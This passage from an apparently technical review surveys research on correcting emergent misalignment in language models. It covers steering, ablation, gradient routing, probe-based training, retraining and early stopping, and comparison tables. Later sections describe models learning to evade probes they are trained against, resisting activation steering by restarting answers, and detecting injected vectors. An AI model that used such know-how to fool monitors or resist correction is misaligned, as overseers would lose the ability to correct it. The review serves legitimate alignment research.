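The toy sum also predicts that subtracting the bad direction during training will make the model worse. With ε = −2, w has to reach 5 to fit the same data, and it stays at 5 when the steering stops.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reported this reversal in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the direction for a misaligned persona. Broadly misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training seeds, with a high of 51.2%. Random vectors of the same length gave 15.5% to 19.4%, so general disturbance does not explain the increase. Halving the steering strength in one seed gave 37.8%. Drake and Eberstadt give the same explanation as in the toy sum, that training compensates for the subtraction by building more of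 the persona into the weights.

The experiment supports the logic of preventative steering but also shows a reliability risk. Subtracting a vector during training can have the opposite effect from subtracting it from a finished model, so an operator who knows only the finished-model case would steer in the wrong direction during training.

The result depends on training that updated every weight, training answers that were openly harmful, and steering that subtracted a fixed vector. Drake and Eberstadt have not repeated this experiment in a larger model or another model family. Their other experiments suggest that the data and the training method matter a lot. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, full fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers 0.34% of the time, compared with 3.41% when they trained small LoRA adapters on the same code. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice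 produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. They think a small adapter can't easily learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it draws on the existing persona.

### Projecting a concept out while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from a model's activations during training. The experimenter first collects candidate directions, either from the latents of a sparse autoencoder or by fine-tuning a copy of the model normally and using principal component analysis to find the directions in which its activations differ most from the original's. The experimenter then inspects the candidates, chooses those that represent an unwanted concept, and fine-tunes the original model while projecting them out of the activations on every forward pass. After training, the model runs without the projection.

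Projection differs from steering away because it sets the amount of the concept to zero instead of shifting it. In the toy sum, the loss becomes ½(0 − 3)² whatever the value of w, so the gradient with respect to w is zero and training does not increase w.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, the original experiments reduced emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler version, using one seed, that projected out only their persona direction. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code, at a rate of 8.0%, compared with 10.4% for the random control.

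Nadaf (2026) tested a stronger version of this approach in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions before any harmful training. Projecting these directions out while the model trained on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also didn't learn to give the bad advice it was trained on, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000.

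That would be welcome if the advice were simply contamination in the training data, but a serious problem if the developers needed the narrow skill, for instance to build a model that finds security flaws. Nadaf measured both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so the experiment can't show whether the projection removed misalignment specifically or the ability to play any bad character.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude from their reversal that removing a persona direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. That conclusion may be too broad, because projection worked on openly bad advice in Nadaf's experiment. However, Nadaf trained LoRA adapters in a larger model and removed several directions, so projection might still fail under full fine-tuning.

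It also matters where the projection is applied. When Nadaf applied it to the weight gradients instead of the activations, misalignment hardly changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%). The two experiments trained different sets of weights, but the result agrees with Grant and colleagues' finding that deleting a component of the gradient gives almost no protection.

### Confining a lesson to chosen weights

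Gradient routing leaves the activations alone and controls which weights each example can update. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, place a mask m on selected activations a and compute

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where "stop" keeps the value of a but prevents gradients from passing back through it. The output is always a, so the model computes the same answer for any mask. With m = 1 the weights behind that activation learn as usual, and with m = 0 they receive no gradient through it.

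In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate decoder given only the last 16 could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

Expand, Route, Ablate is a procedure for removing an ability from a language model. It adds extra neurons to some layers, then trains the model from scratch while directing updates from selected tokens in the unwanted texts mainly to those neurons. It then deletes the neurons and trains the model briefly on acceptable text to repair the damage. The main test used a 28-million-parameter model and children's stories, a fifth of which were about forests and trees and were treated as unwanted. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing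 removed the ability better than leaving the labelled stories out of training did.

Routing can work with incomplete labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They routed the word "California" to one coordinate of a model's residual stream, and that coordinate also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. A small example suggests how this could happen. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights, a and b, the target is 1 on every unwanted example, and labelled examples update only b. If b reaches 1 while a is still 0, unlabelled examples produce no error and so don't change a. Deleting b then removes the whole ability.

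Absorption would be useful for correcting misalignment, because developers can rarely label every example that teaches it. In a simple reinforcement learning environment, Cloud and colleagues separated two behaviours using labels for only 1% of the data. But the Expand, Route, Ablate method works only if developers plan it before training, as with data filtering.

### Training against a probe

A more ambitious approach would read internal directions throughout training and use the readings to decide what the model should learn. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* presents this as the research programme of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. It compares ordinary training to an open-loop system, because developers usually train a model, evaluate it and only then change the training. In its example, a model trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate speech.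 Sparse autoencoder latents show that each update would teach both mathematics and pirate speech, and a suitable algorithm would keep only the mathematics. Eventually, another language model could follow written principles to make such choices for every training example.

The main objection is that a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it. Suppose a behaviour depends on the sum of two activations, h₁ + h₂, the training data favour a sum of 3, and a probe reads only h₁. A developer penalises the reading with weight λ:

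L = ½(h₁ + h₂ − 3)² + ½λh₁²

The loss is zero at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3. The probe's output is then zero but the behaviour is unchanged, so the probe no longer detects behaviour that it could detect before training.

Nadaf cites two experiments that found this kind of failure. Runjin Chen and colleagues penalised activations along a trait direction, but the model represented the trait along other directions. In 2026, Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu penalised latents associated with emergent misalignment, but the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. Nadaf's projection still prevented the misalignment during a second pass, so a hard constraint may be more difficult to evade than a penalty.

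Goodfire accepts that simple versions of probe training fail and that training will get around a plain projection of the gradient. It reports better results from reinforcement learning in which a probe on a frozen copy of the model supplies the reward. According to Goodfire, this reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of training tokens, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. The design plausibly helps because the trained model can affect the frozen copy only through the text it writes. Changing its internal representations alone would not change the reward, although it could still learn to write text that misleads the probe. The essay describes this work as forthcoming, and the company has a commercial interest in the approach.

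Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested a related method that subtracts an internal score for an unwanted concept from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward and s is the score, which can come from a probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder latent. When training also penalises departures from the original model with weight β, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β = 1 and the reward accidentally gives confident-sounding answers an extra point, their odds relative to other answers rise by a factor of 2.7, and subtracting that point removes the incentive to sound confident.

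Bhalla and colleagues planted one of five traits, such as overconfidence or excessive formality, in 5% of the data used to train Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting the score substantially reduced the traits, and so did steering the model towards them during training, though the size of the reduction varied. Developers correcting an unexpected fault would not know in advance which trait to look for, as these researchers did. Goodfire staff worked on both this paper and Grant and colleagues' study, so independent replication would be valuable. A penalty on an internal signal also restored caution in the search agents described in the previous section, which provides some separate support.

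These results are compatible if evasion depends on what the rest of the training rewards. In the two failures, the data kept teaching the trait while the penalty opposed it, so a model could lower its loss by hiding the trait from the penalty. Goodfire's probe supplied the reward itself, and Bhalla and colleagues tried to cancel the incentive at its source. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varied the incentive and kept the probe the same.

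Training a model against a probe makes the probe less trustworthy as a test, even when the training succeeds, because the model has been optimised to score well on it. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The second set would need to detect the fault differently, since two probes trained on the same examples could easily miss the same evasion.

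## One misaligned model corrected in several ways

Researchers have tried most of these methods on emergent misalignment, so it offers the best chance of comparing them. In most of the experiments, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence condition keeps gibberish out of the count, but it also lets an intervention lower the misalignment rate by making the model incoherent. If 30 of 100 answers are misaligned and an intervention turns 15 of them into nonsense, the measured rate halves although no answer has improved.

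### The persona that fine-tuning recruits

A steering vector or an ablated direction can correct this fault only if the model represents it compactly. Work from 2025 suggested that it does. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that different harmful datasets shifted models in similar directions, and that a single direction could both cause the misalignment and remove it, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2025, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a "misaligned persona" latent in GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt report that the latent existed before the harmful fine-tuning and that steering it could make the model better or worse.

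Nadaf looked for such a structure in an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the contrast between reckless and careful speakers described in the previous section. He repeated the procedure separately for code, medicine, finance and sports. Each domain gave four directions in a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, and he measured how far two such sets coincide. If the columns of U and V are the directions of the two sets, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others in its set, this amounts to

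overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random sets would score about 0.0008. The four domains scored 0.513 on average, about as much as if any two of them had two of their four directions in common and nothing else. Most of this shared structure was distinct from writing style, with which it had an overlap of only 0.182.

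Adding the shared structure to the activations of the unmodified model made it misaligned. As Nadaf raised the strength, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. Over this range, steering meets Millidge's modest requirement, although here it increases misalignment. At higher strengths, the text became incoherent and the measured rate of misalignment fell.

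The persona probably corresponds to different directions in different models. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions they found in the base and chat versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The cosine similarity was about 0.80, but it fell to about 0.31 after whitening, the rescaling that LEACE also uses. Much of the apparent agreement therefore arose because activations in general vary more in some directions than in others.

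Fine-tuning also does not always draw on the persona. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with the smallest possible LoRA adapter (rank 1), 10.4% of its answers were misaligned. With a rank-64 adapter, which can make more complex changes, 1.3% were. Smaller Qwen models stayed at or below about 2% whatever the rank.

### Steering the finished model

Herbster and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then tried to correct it with a steering vector for honesty. They built the vector from the original model, using 50 scenarios in which it had to admit or hide a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A linear classifier trained on the honest and dishonest replies supplied the steering direction and a threshold m. They steered the activation at each token only if its projection ρ on that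 direction was below m.

They tested two ways of setting the push. One moves every low projection to the same target value. The other reflects it across the threshold:

ρ ← ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 0 and α = 1, a projection of −2 becomes 2. The experimenters used α = 4, which turns −2 into 14 but −0.1 into only 0.7, so tokens with projections close to the threshold change little.

The financial advice had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering to a target reduced it to 24.2%, and reflection reduced it to 20.8%. The average alignment score rose from 45.2 to about 61, still far below the original model's 98.7. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the score had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the two steering methods raised it to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively. The steered model was therefore more honest than the original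 but still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, since a model can recommend a reckless investment without contradicting its own beliefs.

Herbster and colleagues' result supports the claim that the old honesty vector still works after emergent misalignment. This is useful because a developer could build vectors from a trusted version of a model and use them on later versions. The result does not establish their stronger conclusion that emergent misalignment leaves the honesty direction unrotated. The target method also lowered the ordinary Llama model's MMLU score from 82.2 to 65.8, while reflection lowered it to 78.9. Many neutral tokens fell below the honesty threshold, so the condition meant to spare harmless text often failed to do so.

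Sparse autoencoder latents produced larger reductions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. They then compared each model with a copy trained on good advice from the same field, listed the latents whose activity differed most, and chose about 30 per model by reading their descriptions.

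To correct a model, they either weakened latents that could cause misalignment or strengthened latents that the harmful training had suppressed. The table gives three of the best results from strengthening, all for models trained on medical advice.

| Model | Latent strengthened | Misaligned before (%) | Misaligned after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | claims to be an assistant | 22.92 | 1.67 |
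| Qwen 2.5 7B | warnings about safety and consent | 20.74 | 2.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50 | 1.25 |

Most of these corrections also worked in the other two fields, but models trained on bad security advice remained difficult to correct. Neither strategy reduced the number of incoherent answers. The best cases probably overstate how well the method works, because each rate comes from the same eight questions with 30 answers each, and trying more latents and strengths on those questions makes the best result look better.

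How strongly a latent induced misalignment was a poor predictor of how well it could be used to correct it. The strongest inducers in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to correct the misaligned models across the three fields. Vetter and colleagues suggest that weakening a latent works best when the latent matches the mechanism behind that model's misalignment. If so, an operator has to test candidate corrections on the misaligned model itself rather than choose one by finding out what makes a healthy model misbehave.

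### Removing the persona after training

Ablation had a moderate effect on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become misaligned after training on openly harmful data. Drake and Eberstadt removed the model's own persona direction, and its misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%. Their description suggests that they removed it after training, although Nadaf treats this as the same operation as his projection during training.

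In Nadaf's experiments, projecting out the persona subspace throughout training prevented the misalignment completely, as the previous section described. Projecting it out of an already misaligned model during text generation removed only 36% of the misalignment, with a confidence interval from 17% to 52%. Removing a random subspace made almost no difference. The persona therefore seems necessary for the misalignment to form, at least in this model, but once the misalignment exists, the model may express it in other ways too. Another possible explanation is that the projection has a weaker effect when applied after training.

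Editing the persona out of the weights worked even worse. Nadaf tried three edits, judging them by how much more probability the model assigned to prepared misaligned answers than to aligned ones. In one, he subtracted the persona component from the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. This component was only 0.3% of the change, and misalignment did not fall. In another, he altered the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they could no longer write along the persona directions. He then measured how strongly he had to inject the persona to bring the misalignment back. He expected a true removal to require a stronger injection, but the edited model required the same strength as the unedited one.

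The injection test may be too demanding for this edit, which changes what some layers write but not how later layers respond to what they read. A second check gives stronger evidence that the edit failed. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the space the edit was supposed to have cleared. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weights, but Nadaf found that fine-tuning had mostly changed other parts of the weights. An edit aimed at those parts might succeed, but he did not try one after training.

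### Retraining on good examples

OpenAI's study of persona latents found that briefly retraining a misaligned model on good data could realign it. *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) examined how long such repairs last by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in cycles on bad, then good, then bad financial advice again. The bad advice came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4o wrote safe answers to the same 6,000 questions.

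The apparent quick cure mentioned at the start of this reference took about 40 good examples. The model then stayed aligned even when the experimenters resumed training it on bad advice, so the good examples seemed to have made it resistant. But the safe answers had been much longer than the harmful ones, and when the experimenters cut them to the same length, the bad advice could misalign the model again.

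According to the paper's abstract, rapid realignment largely disappears when the answers' lengths are matched, but the results mainly show that the immunity disappears. Nadaf favors the second reading, in which retraining can still repair the model quickly but doesn't protect it from the next batch of bad data. This is tolerable in a feedback loop as long as someone tests the model after every round. 40 is not a reliable estimate of how much data a repair needs, because both the length and the content of the answers contributed to the effect.

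### Preventing the fault

Stopping the harmful training earlier can make repair unnecessary. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models repeatedly during 40 steps of training on insecure code. For each model, they looked for the last saved version whose alignment score did not differ significantly from that of a copy trained on secure code. Seven combinations of model and random seed eventually became misaligned. In five of them, that last version had already learned at least 90% of the coding task, and in the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, had learned at least 93% by step 8.

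The lack of a significant difference does not prove that a version is aligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

Early stopping also depends on the model learning the task before it becomes misaligned. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task without doing so. The task was to give dangerous advice, so learning it may be hard to separate from becoming misaligned. The method suits developers who want a narrow skill from imperfect data better than those whose data directly teach harm.

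OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not let the researchers save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The difference in alignment between the models trained on insecure and secure code shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 on a ten-point scale. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

Any claim that a safeguard prevents misalignment needs an unprotected model for comparison. Insecure code did not consistently misalign most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, so a safeguard tried on one of those models might seem to work even if it did nothing.

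Inoculation prompting changes the training examples instead of the amount of training. The developer adds an instruction to the examples that asks for the bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and omits it after training. The method resembles preventative steering, but supplies the trait with a prompt instead of a vector. When Drake and Eberstadt used it on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and the coherence of the model's code rose from 65% to 87%. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier test in GPT-4.1 mini, where the rate fell from about 20% to about 3%. However, targeted prompts could still bring out much of the suppressed behaviour, another example of conditional behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

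Spreading the bad examples over more subjects does not seem to reduce misalignment. Nadaf kept the total amount of bad text fixed and either drew it from one field or divided it among four. The mixture produced misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single fields, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

### The results side by side

The table collects the main attempts. "While active" means that the correction ends when the operator switches it off.

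| Method and study | Change in misalignment | Data needed | Speed | Persistence | Off-target effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty steering, Llama 70B (Herbster and colleagues) | 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8% | 50 scenarios | every token | while active | MMLU down 16 or 3 points in the ordinary model |
| Latent steering, best cases (Vetter and colleagues) | 21–28% to 1–3% | a trained autoencoder and a comparison model | every token | while active | incoherence did not fall |
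| Persona ablation, finished Qwen 14B (Nadaf) | about a third removed | paired persona prompts | every token | while active | not reported |
| Persona edits to weights, Qwen 14B (Nadaf) | no reliable reduction | paired persona prompts | one edit | persona re-formed | some loss of the trained task |
| Retraining, Qwen 14B (*An Emergent Mirage*) | sharp fall | about 40 long answers at first, uncertain with matched lengths | a few training steps | new bad data undid it | not reported |
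| Early stopping on insecure code (Schreiber and Goldstein) | no significant misalignment | tests of saved versions | during training | mixed under adversarial prompts | 0–25% of the task not learned |
| Lower learning rate, GPT-4o (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 76.5% smaller gap | none | during training | not reported | 2.3% of task performance lost |
| Inoculation prompt, Qwen 32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | 4.75% to 0.0% | one added instruction | during training | prompts revived behaviour in another model | code became more coherent |
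| Persona projection in training, Qwen 14B (Nadaf) | 27.7% to 0.0% | paired persona prompts | during training | held for a second pass | trained task lost |

The studies in these rows differ too much to be ranked. The models range from 7 to 671 billion parameters, and the harmful data ranges from code with hidden flaws to openly reckless advice. The judges also differ. Vetter and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, Nadaf used a Qwen model, and Schreiber and Goldstein used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score, from 0 to 10, how the models completed sentences. Even studies with the same thresholds can calculate rates differently. When Drake and Eberstadt reproduced an earlier experiment, the rate was 6.6% of coherent answers but 4.8% of all answers. When his own experiments used different questions or judging runs, Nadaf compares each rate only with its own control.

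Some comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Nadaf used the same model, questions and judge to compare the two timings of projection, so the advantage of projecting during training is fairly secure for that model. The advantage of reflection over a fixed target is less clear in Herbster and colleagues' experiment. Reflection left fewer misaligned answers and preserved more knowledge, but it restored slightly less honesty.

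Developers who already have a misaligned model can't use the preventive methods without training it again. Of the methods left to them, steering with a well-chosen latent had the largest measured effect, and retraining is the obvious candidate for a correction that lasts without further intervention. None of these studies compared the two on the same model. Developers could sensibly steer the model while they prepare to retrain it, then turn steering off and test whether the retrained model behaves well without it.

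### Faults that nobody planted

Emergent misalignment may be easier to undo than a fault that arises in ordinary training, just as the invented birth years were easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining. The experimenters know its cause and introduced it with a short fine-tune, often through a small adapter. A tendency that develops during long reinforcement learning could be more closely tied to abilities the developers want to keep.

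Vetter and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the planted fault is shallow. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misalignment latents, and found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Training on these human-written texts, reformatted as answers, produced at most 4.58% misaligned answers, and about a third of the answers from the model with that rate were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.42% misaligned answers, with fewer than 10% incoherent. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona the model already has to its role as an assistant. If so, a correction would only have to detach that persona, which should be easier than removing something the model had built up gradually.

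However, Herbster and colleagues also tested ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had not been deliberately misaligned. Without steering, it was honest on only 53.6% of the MASK questions. Their two steering methods raised this to 81.2% and 75.5%, within two points of the scores they reached in the misaligned model. The same vector therefore worked about equally well in both models for this kind of dishonesty. But MASK pressures the model to lie, so the result may not extend to harmful tendencies that appear unprompted.

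## Models that detect or compensate for an intervention

A correction has less effect if the rest of the network offsets it. In the error equation from the start of this reference, g is how far one unit of push moves the system. If the network cancels a share r of every push, only (1 − r)·g is left. With gk = 0.5 and r = 0.7, the error shrinks by 15% per round instead of 50%. If r were above 1, each push would increase the error. A network can offset an intervention without having been trained against it, unlike in the probe evasion described earlier. Cases range from later layers that automatically offset a change to models that can report that someone has altered their activations.

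### Later layers that cancel part of a change

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model by replacing the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. The logit of the model's top answer fell by much less than the disabled layer had contributed to it. When a middle layer was disabled, where the effect was strongest, changes later in the network made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a contribution of 2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

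Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which suppressed the top answer less than they normally do. Nothing in training had obviously prepared the model for missing parts, since its developers had not used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

The effect is less regular for smaller components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families while they processed ordinary text. Later layers usually repaired only part of the loss, and the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution (r above 1), so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

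Some of this repair is simple arithmetic. Before choosing a token, the network divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so the network divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If the component contributed c to a logit z, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1)·z − (S/S′)·c

With z = 10, c = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is −0.31 (0.2 − 0.51) instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of the repair.

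The rest may not be a reaction to damage either, according to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers set their signal to a series of values λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation it would have for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. The contribution E of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

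E(λ) = b + γλ

A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight. If b = 1 and γ = −3, it contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 when the signal is gone. Someone who compared only the model before and after deletion would conclude that the component had changed to compensate, although b and γ stayed the same.

Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. That proportion can't be generalised, because the researchers had selected components associated with words for truth and falsity. The lines predicted the results at values of λ not used to fit them, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

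Their account may also explain why earlier measurements looked erratic. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement moves it further from 4, to λ = 3, which triples the normal signal. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives λ = −3, which triples the signal and reverses it. Deleting a neuron can therefore have opposite effects on two prompts, and fixed counterweights would respond in opposite ways.

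If this holds more generally, a feedback loop can manage compensation between layers. Opposition in fixed proportion to the push only makes g smaller, so an operator can push harder, as long as this does not damage the model first. But the evidence for a straight-line response comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the response levels off once the signal is past full reversal, so the rule would not hold for very strong pushes.

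### Restarting in the middle of an answer

A model can correct itself partway through an answer while steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday tasks, such as organising a closet, while strengthening a sparse autoencoder latent for an unrelated topic at every token. They adjusted the strength separately for each latent until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake and started again. Its score rose from 0 on the first attempt to 75 on the second, although the second still mentioned Snell's law from optics.

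A judge model counted a restart only when the text announced one. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in about half of those cases, or 3.8% of all steered answers. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. None of the models restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering. The table shows what changed the rate in the large model.

| Condition | Restarted (%) | Restarted and improved (%) |
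|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Instruction to stop and return if going off topic | 31.7 | 14.8 |
| 26 selected latents set to zero | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Random latents set to zero | 7.9 | 4.2 |

The researchers selected the 26 latents because their activity differed between answers that matched the question and answers that did not. The comparison with random latents suggests that the selected ones contribute to restarts, though most restarts happened without them. The check on new questions is weak evidence because it involved so few restarts. Zeroing all 26 latents lowered the restart rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 answers in each condition, that is a drop from 12 restarts to 9.

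Model size may not explain why the large model did better. McKenzie and colleagues steered it 41% of the way through its layers, and the others between 48% and 62%. They chose the earlier layer partly because recovery was easier to see there, and they suspect that steering earlier leaves the model more layers in which to correct the disturbance. Their count also leaves out any model that returned to the topic without saying so.

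Reading off-topic text can be enough to make a model restart its answer, without any internal sense of being steered. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own reply. The model restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted on the same questions only 2% to 3% of the time, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer.

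The relevance of the text after the restart is harder to explain, because the vector is still active and could make the answer drift off again. In 447 answers that had recovered, the text after the restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When the experimenters supplied an on-topic opening of the same length and let the steered model continue, the continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without any opening. Having relevant text to continue from accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The unexplained part is probably an overestimate, because the 447 answers were selected for having improved and the continuations were not selected this way.

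A loss of 3.8% is small for someone correcting a model, and it might be even smaller for corrective vectors. McKenzie and colleagues left abstract latents out of the experiment because models have trouble recognising steering with them as abnormal. A vector for honesty is abstract, and an honest answer is as relevant to the question as a dishonest one. The effect of the added instruction is more worrying, because anyone who writes prompts for a steered model could weaken the steering with a similar instruction. Developers who rely on steering should test it against such instructions.

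### Reporting an injected concept

A model might also detect steering before it has written anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey told Claude models that an experimenter might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. In one trial, the injected vector was the difference between activations for text in capital letters and for ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought, apparently related to loudness or shouting.

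The timing of such reports matters because a model steered towards a topic will eventually mention it, and could then infer from its own words that something is wrong. Claude reported the injection before it had written any text that revealed it, so the information must have come from its activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

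Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that an injection can change how a model accounts for its own behaviour. When the experimenter inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply, Claude later described it as an accident. When the experimenter also injected a vector for bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a steered model to identify which parts of its behaviour come from the steering.

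Researchers dispute what these models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a test with only steered and unsteered trials cannot distinguish a model that detects changes to its activations from one that detects anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported that their activations had been altered in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish steering from the effect of the prompt. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models in this way, but a general ability to detect unusual states would explain their own results. That ability would be unreliable for a model trying to resist correction, because odd prompts would also trigger it.

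A model's reports may understate what it detects, however. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of injections inside three open models, and the signal in all three was weaker in the final layers than in earlier ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that models can also detect an anomaly without identifying the concept behind it, and then make one up.

### Better detection, easier steering

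Training makes detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to say whether an experimenter had injected a vector and which concept it represented. On 121 concepts not used in training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. The weakest of the seven models detected 43.3% of injections.

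Their theory says that detection depends on how large a push is compared with the normal variation of the activations. For a vector v added with strength α, the ratio of signal to noise is

α·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ describes how activations usually vary from prompt to prompt. If v has length 1 and points along a direction in which activations typically vary by 1, a push of 2 has a ratio of 2. Where they vary by 4, the ratio is 0.5 and the push is much harder to notice. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. The models had learned to detect a particular family of directions, though. They caught at most 9% of vectors whose cosine similarity with the usual difference of averages was below 0.3, even when these were equally long.

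These models became easier to steer after they were trained to detect steering. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards a chosen wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. In all five, steering produced that answer more often after the detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B, which detected 90.8% of injections, had the largest increase, from 14.1% to 39.6%.

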